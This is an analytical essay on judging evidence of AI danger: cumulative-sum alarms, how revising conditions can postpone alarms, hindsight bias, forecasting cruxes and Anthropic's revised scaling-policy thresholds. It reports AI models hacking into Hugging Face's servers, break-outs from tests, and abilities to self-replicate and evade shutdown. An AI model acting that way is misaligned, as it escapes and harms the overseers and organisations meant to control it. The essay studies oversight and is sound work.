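Evidence about an AI agent usually arrives as a series of incidents, and someone can find a plausible excuse for nearly every one. Factories had a similar problem with machines that began to make slightly worse parts, since any single bad part could be due to chance. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page published a method for such cases, the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) detector.

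Suppose an agent that keeps to its limits still causes a worrying incident in 5% of weeks, perhaps through honest errors, and a dangerous agent causes one in 20% of weeks. An incident is four times as probable if the agent is dangerous, so after a week with an incident the observer adds the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, to a running sum. A quiet week is a little less probable if the agent is dangerous (80% against 95%), so the observer subtracts 0.17. The sum never goes below zero:

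> new sum = max(0, old sum + ln(probability if dangerous / probability if safe))

The observer raises the alarm when the sum reaches a chosen height h. Without the floor at zero, a long quiet period could push the sum far below zero, and a later change for the worse would take much longer to show. With h = ln 100, about 4.61, four incidents within nine weeks are enough to raise the alarm. Eight quiet weeks lower the sum by roughly as much as one incident raises it.

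According to *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019), the average time to a false alarm is at least exp(h), which here means at least 100 weeks. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give an approximation for how long a real change takes to detect. It is h divided by the average amount that the sum rises per observation after the change:

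> 0.20 × 1.39 − 0.80 × 0.17 ≈ 0.14 per week, and 4.61 / 0.14 ≈ 33 weeks

The first figure is only a lower bound. An exact calculation for these rates gives an average of about 1,800 weeks between false alarms and about 30 weeks to detect a dangerous agent. An author could therefore lower h considerably and still have few false alarms.

Lowering the alarm height, h, too far causes false alarms, as Xie and colleagues illustrate with simulated data whose average shifts very slightly after the 500th observation. No one could see the shift by looking at the data. CUSUM detects it 60 observations later with h at 2. Setting h to 1 would have detected the shift sooner, but would also have caused a false alarm at observation 112.

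No method avoids this trade-off. The mathematician Gary Lorden compared detectors by their worst-case delay and showed that CUSUM comes close to the best possible result when false alarms are very rare. George Moustakides later proved that it is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion, according to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012). The proofs assume that the observer knows both rates and that the observations are independent. If one misconfigured test produces five incidents in a month, they are not independent, and counting them as five separate pieces of evidence would badly exaggerate the danger.

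Factories also use an older method, the Shewhart chart, which compares only the latest observation with a limit. In the example, a single incident scores 1.39 and the limit is 4.61, so this method would never trigger the alarm, however many incidents there were. People make the same mistake when they discuss each AI incident on its own, find an innocent explanation that is more likely than not, and move on to the next. Each explanation may be reasonable, but they overlook how improbable so many incidents would be if the agent were safe.

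The height h should also reflect the harm from late and false alarms. If the alarm takes 33 weeks and the monthly risk is 1%, there is about a 7% chance that the harm comes first. An observer who initially puts the probability of danger at 1 in 1,000, and would act at 1%, needs evidence about 10 times as probable under danger as under safety. That corresponds roughly to a height of ln 10, or 2.3, which cuts the expected delay by half, to about 16 weeks.

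### How revisions can postpone an alarm for ever

Suppose the author revises the condition after every third incident and restarts the sum at zero each time, on the grounds that the old incidents belonged to the old condition. Three incidents add at most 4.16, which is less than 4.61, so the alarm will never sound, even if the agent causes an incident every week. A dangerous agent with a 20% weekly rate takes 15 weeks on average to cause three incidents, so the author would need only three or four revisions a year. Each revision might come with a good argument, and a reader who examined them one at a time might accept them all.

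A genuine refinement changes how much incidents should count, but it doesn't require resetting the sum. Suppose the person proposing the safety-test exception says that tests of hacking provoke incidents in 15% of weeks when the agent is safe and 20% when it is dangerous. An incident during such a test should then add ln(0.20/0.15), or 0.29, instead of 1.39. The new weights can also be applied to past incidents, so four test incidents that used to add 5.5 will now add about 1.2. That may well cancel the alarm, but the 1.2 stays in the sum and incidents outside tests keep their full weight.

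A reader can check on the day of the revision whether the author has rescored the old incidents or discarded them. To rescore them, the author must state the 15%, whereas resetting the sum doesn't require any claim about the old incidents. Someone can then check the 15% by running agents with a good record through the same tests.

Sometimes the sum should restart at zero for a new model. Mythos 5's successor, for example, behaved so differently in simulated scenarios that the older model's record should count for little in judging the new one. But if every new model started at zero, a developer that replaced its models every few months would seldom keep one in service for the 33 weeks that detection takes. One solution is to keep a separate sum for the developer's training method, since the reassuring claim is often about the method. A developer that cites three well-behaved models as evidence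 for its method should also count the incidents that earlier models caused.

### Why hindsight may not settle the matter

Contrary to the assumption so far, waiting may never give a clear answer. When people heed a warning, their response can remove the evidence that would have shown it was right.

Before 1 January 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that stored years as two digits. Few serious failures followed. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked and others that the danger had been exaggerated, but a quiet New Year was to be expected in either case. If a protective measure works perfectly, no harm follows whether or not the danger was real, so an observer who gave the danger a 10% chance of being real beforehand should not change that estimate afterwards. Better evidence came from places that had spent little on repairs.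 Several of them also had few serious failures, which suggests that at least some of the spending was unnecessary.

This also distorts the reputations of people who give warnings. A warning becomes famous if people ignore it and disaster follows, but if they heed it and nothing happens, it looks like a false alarm. A critic who counts every warning that wasn't followed by disaster as a mistake will therefore most underrate the people whose warnings did the most good.

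AI developers can recover some of the lost evidence. A developer that halts a training run won't learn what the finished model would have done, but it can keep the unfinished model and test it in a closed simulation. If it doesn't run that test, it can't fairly cite the lack of incidents in the months after the pause as proof that the pause was unnecessary.

Even when the outcome is clear, knowing it changes how people judge earlier decisions. Baruch Fischhoff showed this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Participants read about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated how probable each of four outcomes had been. One group did not know how the war ended. He told each of the other groups that a different outcome had occurred. The uninformed group gave a British victory a probability of about 34%, while the group told that the British had won gave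 it about 57%. In further experiments, he asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still rated the reported outcome as more probable.

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five studies in which students judged medical decisions and gambles. In one case, a surgeon operates on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. The man recovers in some versions and dies in others. The students knew everything relevant that the surgeon had known, so the outcome gave them no more information about the quality of the decision. Across the five studies, participants still rated the thinking as better, or the decision maker as more competent, when things turned out well. Those who were asked said that outcomes should not affect such ratings.

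Suppose readers look back at the March safety-test exception after two years. It will look like an obvious evasion if an agent has caused a disaster by then, and like common sense if nothing has gone wrong. That single outcome is legitimate but limited evidence about whether the revised condition tracks the danger. It is much weaker evidence of whether the author was sincere, or whether a careful reader should have accepted the exception given what was known in March. To judge those questions fairly, readers need a judgement that somebody wrote down before the outcome was known.

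### Acting on AI before the evidence is clear

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied a version of this argument to AI in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He started from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke seep into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Of the participants who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When two actors in the room ignored it, only 10% reported it. Yudkowsky concluded that people may already have seen the smoke before a fire alarm sounds, and that the alarm is useful mainly because it makes leaving the building socially acceptable. He expected no comparable signal for artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's) and thought that people who waited for one would wait too long.

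He also pointed out that experts can be badly wrong about technology they are about to build. Leo Szilard recalled that in 1939, when he was trying to persuade the physicist Enrico Fermi to take the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction in uranium seriously, Fermi called it remote, by which he meant about 10%. Three years later Fermi produced a chain reaction. Their colleague Isidor Rabi was describing an action threshold when he objected that 10% is not remote if people may die of it.

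Events in 2026 only partly support Yudkowsky's prediction. After the Hugging Face break-in, observers disagreed about what it meant, much as he would have expected. But OpenAI paused some of its training, so an incident can lead to costly action even if not everyone agrees it was an alarm.

Google DeepMind has accepted part of the argument as a basis for its planning. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the need to prepare for severe harms before there is clear evidence of the capabilities that would cause them. They add that nobody can wait to see such harms happen before deciding how to prevent them. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the same term but gives equal weight to the danger of acting too early.

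Shah and colleagues limit how early they will act by giving priority to risks whose necessary capabilities they can foresee and leaving more speculative ones to later research. They also assume that AI won't make large sudden jumps in ability relative to the computing power and research effort that go into it. This assumption matters for CUSUM and every other method that learns from small incidents. If progress is gradual, weaker systems should give some warning of what stronger ones will do. But if a single new model is far more capable than the last, the first incident may be the catastrophe, with no earlier incidents to learn from. Even if progress is gradual in this sense, Shah and colleagues think it plausible that automated research will make it fast enough to leave people little time to react.

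In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the case for strong early measures. They argue that AI will spread through society slowly, like electricity, and that nobody can estimate the probability of catastrophe well enough to base policy on it. They also warn that early restrictions can do lasting damage. For example, if governments keep powerful models in the hands of a few companies, those companies gain power, and everyone else depends on them never making a serious mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source, including through stronger defences against hacking and better incident reporting.

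Kapoor and Narayanan developed this further with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). By then they took seriously the possibility that AI could automate AI research, but did not assume that superintelligence would follow. They called societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and urged institutional reform.

The formula can express their argument about lasting harm. A two-week pause is easy to reverse, but a law that entrenches a few companies may last for decades. If that law did a fifth as much harm as it was meant to prevent, the threshold would be 17% instead of 1%. Resilience would also raise the threshold, by making a missed alarm less harmful. If better defences reduced M, the harm from a missed alarm, from 100F to 20F, people could reasonably wait until the danger reached about 5%.

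Their objection to the probabilities is less damaging than it looks. A government that does nothing because it can't estimate p has still made a choice, and that choice makes sense only if p is below some threshold. With M at 100F, the threshold is about 1%, so the government should act whether p is 5% or 30%. The objection is much stronger when people disagree about whether p is 0.1% or 10%, as they do in some disputes about AI.

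Resilience can't fully replace warnings either. Hospitals and network defenders need time to prepare, so somebody has to tell them early which harms to prepare for. And a society can't recover from a harm that permanently removes its control over events. Narayanan and Kapoor think such a harm unlikely, but others in the debate fear it most. Both sides can agree on measures that take few resources and help in either case, since a low F justifies acting at a low p.

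### A trigger that comes late

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the draft would let the US government block a model's release or use only under narrow conditions. The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, must involve either the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage, and must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Officials would also have to find that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, according to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026).

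The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to issue the order, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who had examined the model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the court must consider the harm that blocking the model would do to its developer, its users and the public (F in the terms used above). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of failing to block it (M).

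If a judge took "imminent" to mean more likely than not to happen soon, the government would have to show that the probability of harm was above one half. That threshold would be right only if wrongly blocking a model were as bad as letting the catastrophe happen.

The word "imminent" also limits when the government can act. Before the Hugging Face break-in, nobody could have shown a court that an attack was imminent, because OpenAI did not notice the attack for several days. Nobody has reported that the attack injured people or came near $1 billion in damage, so it probably would not have qualified afterwards either. Independent evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, as Stanciuc notes, but that deadline helps only if somebody recognises the risk in time to go to court.

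Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the approach in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, and that a court should be able to act quickly in an emergency, as it can with urgent workplace dangers. He added that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power when needed. He said the damage figures came directly from California law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate them.

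Mowshowitz, a widely read commentator on AI, replied that workplace dangers are ordinary in size, while mistakes with advanced AI may be impossible to undo. He wants the government to block a dangerous model first and argue about it in court afterwards. He says blocking already works this way in practice, citing Anthropic's Fable 5, but that the improvised first use permanently damaged relations with US allies. His example supports Cimino's concern that a wrong or clumsy order can do serious harm. It also supports a formal procedure for short orders that a developer can quickly challenge, since such an order would have a much lower F than an open-ended ban.

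In response to the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of the draft that would override state laws. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had agreed that the draft could have been handled better. Cimino offered to re-evaluate the damage figures, but that would not by itself make the trigger apply earlier. With a limit of 10 people instead of 50, the government could act against smaller harms, but it would still have to wait until the harm was imminent.

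## Forecasting studies of conditions agreed in advance

People who disagree about AI could try to shorten the wait for a verdict by agreeing beforehand which events of the next few years would change their minds, and by how much. Forecasters call a question about such an event a "crux". In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked two groups with very different views of AI to look for cruxes together. The groups expected the best crux they found to close only about a twentieth of the gap between them.

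### Two groups that stayed apart

The project grew out of a 2022 tournament in which 169 specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with outstanding records in earlier competitions, made forecasts about threats to humanity. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The tournament rewarded participants for sharing persuasive arguments, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's forecasts. Some readers suspected that the two groups had hardly engaged with each other.

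Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), describe the smaller and more intensive follow-up. Its sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two specialists. The concerned group had eleven AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and in moderated calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

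Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because AI risk had started to get attention from governments and the public. By the end, each group could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding probably explains little of the gap.

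### How the researchers scored a crux

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 precise questions that took participants about ten minutes each, and developed four questions meant to take about an hour each. For every question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then used each person's answers to calculate the implied probability of a catastrophe if the event didn't happen.

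The first score, the value of information, measures how much a person expects to learn from the answer. It uses a logarithmic measure of the distance between a new estimate and an old one:

> d(new, old) = new × log(new / old) + (1 − new) × log((1 − new) / (1 − old))

The score is the average of this distance over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each answer is. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. Her estimate would rise to 28% if that happened and fall to 15.7% if it didn't. With logarithms to base 10, the question scores:

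> 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00266 ≈ 0.0045

Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would score 0.217, so the question gives Alice about 2% of the most she could learn. Even the concerned group's better questions typically give only about this much.

The second score, the value of discrimination, measures how far the answer would bring two people together. The best question on this score was whether METR, or an evaluator like it, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade being switched off "in the wild". The researchers compared all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. For the median pair, whom they call Blake and Yael, the figures were:

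| | Blake (sceptical) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate in 2023 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If an evaluator finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If no evaluator finds them by 2030 | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, and the researchers combined these estimates into 22%. Weighting by that probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the researchers' logarithmic scale, the reduction is 5.35%.

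An evaluator could find the abilities in any month, and Blake and Yael would then disagree more than they do now. They would be expected to agree more only if nobody found the abilities by the end of 2030, which can't be known sooner. They would have to wait more than seven years for that, even with the best crux for this pair.

Some questions would be expected to widen the disagreement. One was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk by 2030. The answer would have mattered a great deal to the concerned group, but the median sceptic would not have changed their estimate at all. Each group's most informative question before 2030 was whether people who already shared its views would change their minds.

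### Which events had happened by December 2026

The table gives the median answers to six of the questions. The medians in a row may come from different people, so they don't always average out to the group's original estimate.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned / sceptical | Concerned estimate of catastrophe: if yes / if no | Sceptical estimate of catastrophe: if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|
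| Evaluator finds that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.10% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| Developer tries to disable a costly AI after it seeks power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 17.8% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage within three days | 17% / 3% | 32% / 22% | 0.25% / 0.10% |
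| AI forecasts better than a team of superforecasters | 33% / 19% | 26% / 21% | 0.20% / 0.10% |
| Three of five alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

The mathematical event has happened. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude, and the community behind the proof-checking language Lean certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The hypothesis was on the list twice, as one of David Hilbert's problems and as a Millennium Prize Problem. For the event to count formally, a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers still has to rule that AI supplied the key pieces.

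In 2023 the sceptics thought such a proof more likely than the concerned group did. The median sceptic expected it not to change their estimate of the risk of catastrophe, and the median concerned participant expected to worry slightly less. So a sceptic from the project who now says the proof doesn't change their estimate is repeating a position they recorded three years earlier. Without that record, they would seem to be changing their criteria after the fact.

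The question about a developer disabling its own AI is harder to settle. The question is whether the developer tried to "disable or destroy" the system, and the rules count autonomous hacking as seeking power. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers, and OpenAI then paused some of its training. People can dispute whether that pause counts, and whether the models were acting autonomously when a test had told them to hack something. People were already having these arguments about the break-in, and the crux has not resolved them.

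A break-out of this kind also does not satisfy the METR question, which requires all three abilities in real or closely simulated conditions. That question remains open until the end of 2030 unless an evaluator finds sooner that its requirements have been met.

The comparison with superforecasters is set for 2030, but there are early results. In early 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus ran a tournament in which 173 AI bots, most of them entered by people outside Metaculus, forecast on 297 scored questions about events whose outcomes nobody yet knew. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters still led the individual bots on Metaculus's leaderboard. It is skeptical of papers that claim AI has caught up, because they test models on questions that already have answers, which the models may have read. In February 2026 the Institute published a survey of superforecasters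 on when AI would beat them on its forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* says that the Institute's summary made them sound more bullish about AI than the full report did. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer.

The Institute has published no follow-up with the same 22 people, so it is unknown whether they changed their estimates as they had said they would. The 2023 project gives some reason to doubt that they did. Concerned participants often said that particular government policies would hardly change their estimates, yet several lowered them during the project because policymakers were paying attention, one from 60% to 30%. More thought could also change answers. When asked about two AI disasters of increasing size, the median concerned participant gave a 37% risk of catastrophe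 after ten minutes' work and 17% when given an hour.

### How accurate the earlier forecasts were

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both kinds of forecaster had underestimated AI, especially superforecasters. Models did much better than most people expected on three benchmarks, and in July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

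| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These errors matter for the 2023 project because nine of its eleven sceptics were superforecasters from the tournament. But the errors don't show that the sceptics are wrong about catastrophe. The sceptics already gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, slightly higher than the concerned group's estimate. Their doubts were mostly about whether such an AI would want to kill everyone, and whether it could.

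Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons, the two kinds of forecaster were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend, but the median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than individuals were.

The Institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term estimates to trust, but the correlations were all close to zero. This is discouraging for anyone who wants an early verdict, but the result is limited because the tournament's organisers hadn't chosen the short-term questions for how well they would distinguish between two views of AI risk. A larger set of questions resolves in 2030.

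Specialists' more recent forecasts may also have been too cautious. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Spread evenly over the fifteen years, that would be 4% a year. The Riemann proof arrived about a year after the paper. One surprise can't discredit a 60% forecast, but it fits the earlier pattern of overly cautious forecasts.

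### What a recorded crux can settle

Forecasters using a crux record in advance what would count as the event happening, how likely each of them thinks it is, and what their estimate on the main question would become if it happened. If it does happen, other people can compare each forecaster's new estimate with the one they said they would adopt, instead of relying on memories of earlier views, which hindsight distorts.

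They still can't tell from this whether a departure from the promise is fair. Suppose an evaluator reports in 2028 that a model has all three abilities in the METR question, and a sceptic who had promised to move from 0.1% to 1% stays at 0.1%. The sceptic says that the wording was met in only a technical sense. That could be an evasion. But the promised 1% was an average over all the ways in which the answer might be yes. The sceptic may have thought in 2023 that a yes had a 20% chance of being truly alarming, with a 4.6% risk of catastrophe, and an 80% chance of being trivial, with the risk still at 0.1%:

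> 0.20 × 4.6% + 0.80 × 0.1% = 1%

If the event happens only in its trivial version, the sceptic can stay at 0.1% without contradicting anything they believed. Rosenberg and colleagues say that better wording can reduce this problem but not remove it. Panels of experts can rule on whether the event took place, but that doesn't determine how much anyone should now worry.

Reservations help if people write them down early. One sceptic, whom the researchers call James, objected in 2023 that the three abilities might exist only "barely", that nothing in the question required an AI to harm anyone, and that a yes would probably prompt better safeguards. James could fairly repeat those points in 2028, while someone who thought of them only after the evaluator's report would have a weaker claim, even though the points would be just as true. Asking for separate estimates for a barely met condition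 and a clearly met one would be better still, because a single estimate averages the two cases and hides the difference.

### Weak evidence or the wrong questions

One reading of the 5% is that events before 2030 give little evidence about a catastrophe that might come decades later. Part of the reason is arithmetic. A person's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, so a sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of raising it to 1%. Another part is that the two groups disagreed about much more than AI. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and expected the world to change slowly, while the concerned group thought that less intelligent species usually fare badly when a more intelligent one arrives. When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included severe harms short of extinction,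 the medians were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. Much of their dispute is therefore about timing, and a 2030 deadline can test only the earliest part of it.

The other reading is that the participants failed to find the right questions, and there is direct evidence that some of the questions were bad. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems with different goals would all tend to seek resources and protect themselves. Yet a question about four peer-reviewed demonstrations of this had no value for the median person in either group. One participant thought such demonstrations would be too easy to produce, and another couldn't tell who would judge them. The METR question was about a similar topic and did far better. With only eleven people in each group, many of the rankings were also largely due to chance.

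The researchers also asked about each event separately. Someone unconvinced by one surprise might be convinced by four, just as a run of incidents can be strong evidence even when each has a plausible excuse. Asking the same people about combinations of events would help to separate the two readings. If even the combinations hardly narrowed the gap, the first reading would be much more plausible. The 5% figure is for the best single question that 22 people found in eight weeks. A better one may exist, but it would have to be much better to bring 0.12% and 20% close together.

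The 5% is also slightly the wrong number for anyone writing an alarm condition. Both scores give little weight to events that people think unlikely, however much those events would change their estimates, and alarm conditions are often about such events. The median sceptic thought the METR finding only 1% likely but would have raised their estimate of the risk tenfold, to 1%, if it occurred. That is roughly the threshold for action when a missed alarm is a hundred times as bad as a false one, provided the action would prevent the harm. The concerned group was far above that threshold from the start. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy as a 25% chance. People who think this way can agree on an alarm without first agreeing on the probability.

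## Company records of revised alarm thresholds

AI companies already publish alarms of this kind. Anthropic was the first, in September 2023, when its Responsible Scaling Policy listed abilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions the company would then take. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. The companies revise these documents often and date each version, so outsiders can compare the old wording with the new on the day it appears. Anthropic has promised to publish every new version by the date it takes effect and to log what changed.

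A company can change the threshold that sets off the alarm or the response to it. Similarly, a town council could repaint its flood mark higher up the post, or keep the mark and promise sandbags instead of an evacuation. A new mark may be a better sign of a flood, but a promise of sandbags gives no information about the river. To judge the switch to sandbags, people need to know how much harm each response would prevent.

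### How the threshold for AI research changed

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The fear is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, which then build even better ones. When Anthropic added the threshold in October 2024, it explained that AI progress might become too fast for the company to assess and deal with new risks. Anthropic has since reworded the threshold several times.

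| Version | Result that would meet the threshold | Promised response |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | AI that can "significantly advance AI development" | No further training or deployment without adequate safeguards |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Lower level: AI could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Upper level: AI could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | As before, with an "affirmative case" at the lower level that risks were acceptable |
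| 3.0, February 2026 | AI could compress "two years of 2018-2024 AI progress into a single year" | Work towards published goals and regular reports on risk, with no general promise to pause |
| 3.4, July 2026 | AI could replace all the company's researchers and engineers, or the pace of progress doubles, plausibly because of AI, and seems set to rise further | Largely as in 3.0 |

"Effective scaling" means growth in computing power, adjusted for improvements in how efficiently algorithms use it.

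The 2023 policy had a different threshold, for AI that could replicate itself and adapt without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic changed this to a "checkpoint", which required more testing but no longer triggered stronger safeguards automatically. The company said it now believed that these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, did not need such safeguards. Readers could see at once that the same result would now bring a weaker response, but the changelog gave no new evidence for the company's change of belief. The break-outs of 2026 are relevant to that belief but don't settle whether it was right, because a model that escapes from a test may still be unable to keep itself running.

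In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the lower level of its AI research threshold and kept a version of the upper one. The alarm now triggers later, since an AI that could do a junior researcher's job might speed up research by much less than a factor of two. A speedup is also something people can measure, whereas they could argue for years about whether a model had automated a job. However, the change leaves undecided whether Anthropic's models have passed the old lower level. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that an unreleased model scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Under the 2025 wording, the company would have had to say whether 62.8% was enough to replace an entry-level researcher, but it no longer has to.

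Version 3.1, in April, changed how Anthropic would measure the threshold. The company described most of the version's changes as clarifications but acknowledged that this one included "some substantive changes" to better reflect its "underlying intent." That appeal to intent has some support, even though anyone can make one after the fact, because Anthropic had documented the danger in 2024 and readers could ask whether the new measure tracked it more closely.

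### The July 2026 wording

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company gives two tests and needs to meet only one. The substitution test asks whether its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost. The acceleration test has four requirements:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in AI's overall capabilities.
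- The pace must be double what the company would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

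Doubling the rate of progress requires more than doubling the yearly gain, because gains multiply. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computing power still only triples, algorithms must improve 27-fold, which normally takes three years. If AI doubled only the speed of algorithmic research, the overall rate would therefore rise by just half.

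The July revision also settled a case that the earlier wording had left open. Suppose AI progress used to run at 10 units a year. The remaining problems are harder, so people working without AI would now manage only 5, but AI tools bring the total back to 10. AI has doubled the pace people would manage without it, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the trend might continue rather than accelerate. It added that the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and had "proven difficult to operationalize".

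Readers could judge much of this on 8 July, when the revision took effect. The revision narrowed the threshold, and Anthropic gave a specific reason that fitted the danger it had named. Readers could also see a weakness, since the pace in the example would jump from 10 to 20 if the problems stopped getting harder, perhaps because of a new idea. A company that already depends on AI for half its progress may also be losing track of its own research, which is a danger in itself. The exclusion therefore suits an alarm for runaway progress better than one for lost oversight.

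Anthropic's next risk report covered its models as of 15 July, a week after the change, and METR has since said that the company may already have crossed the threshold by then. Mowshowitz would allow companies to loosen their rules on good evidence, but he wants a much higher bar when a pending event prompts the change. Nobody outside Anthropic can yet say whether a pending event prompted this one.

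Later evidence suggests that Anthropic probably did not rewrite the threshold to avoid declaring it met. The exclusion applies only when overall progress is steady or slowing, and METR found that progress had sped up. Anthropic also declared the threshold met under the narrower wording in November, within about four months of the change.

### What the August report left out

Every three to six months, Anthropic assesses in a Risk Report how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the danger. METR reviewed the first report, from February 2026, and concluded that its evidence was inadequate to show that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted that the risk was very low, because other evidence, including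 METR's own tests, indicated that the model could not do the research in question.

The contents of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) list the updated threshold for AI research first among the changes to the policy. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2.

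METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It thought readers would have learned more from "roughly two" than from "less than two", which is a fair criticism. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than any reasonable margin of error, but it formally determines whether there is an alarm. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify how confident the company must be before it has to act. An estimate this close to 2 would be enough to act on for anyone who thinks a missed alarm is much worse than a false one.

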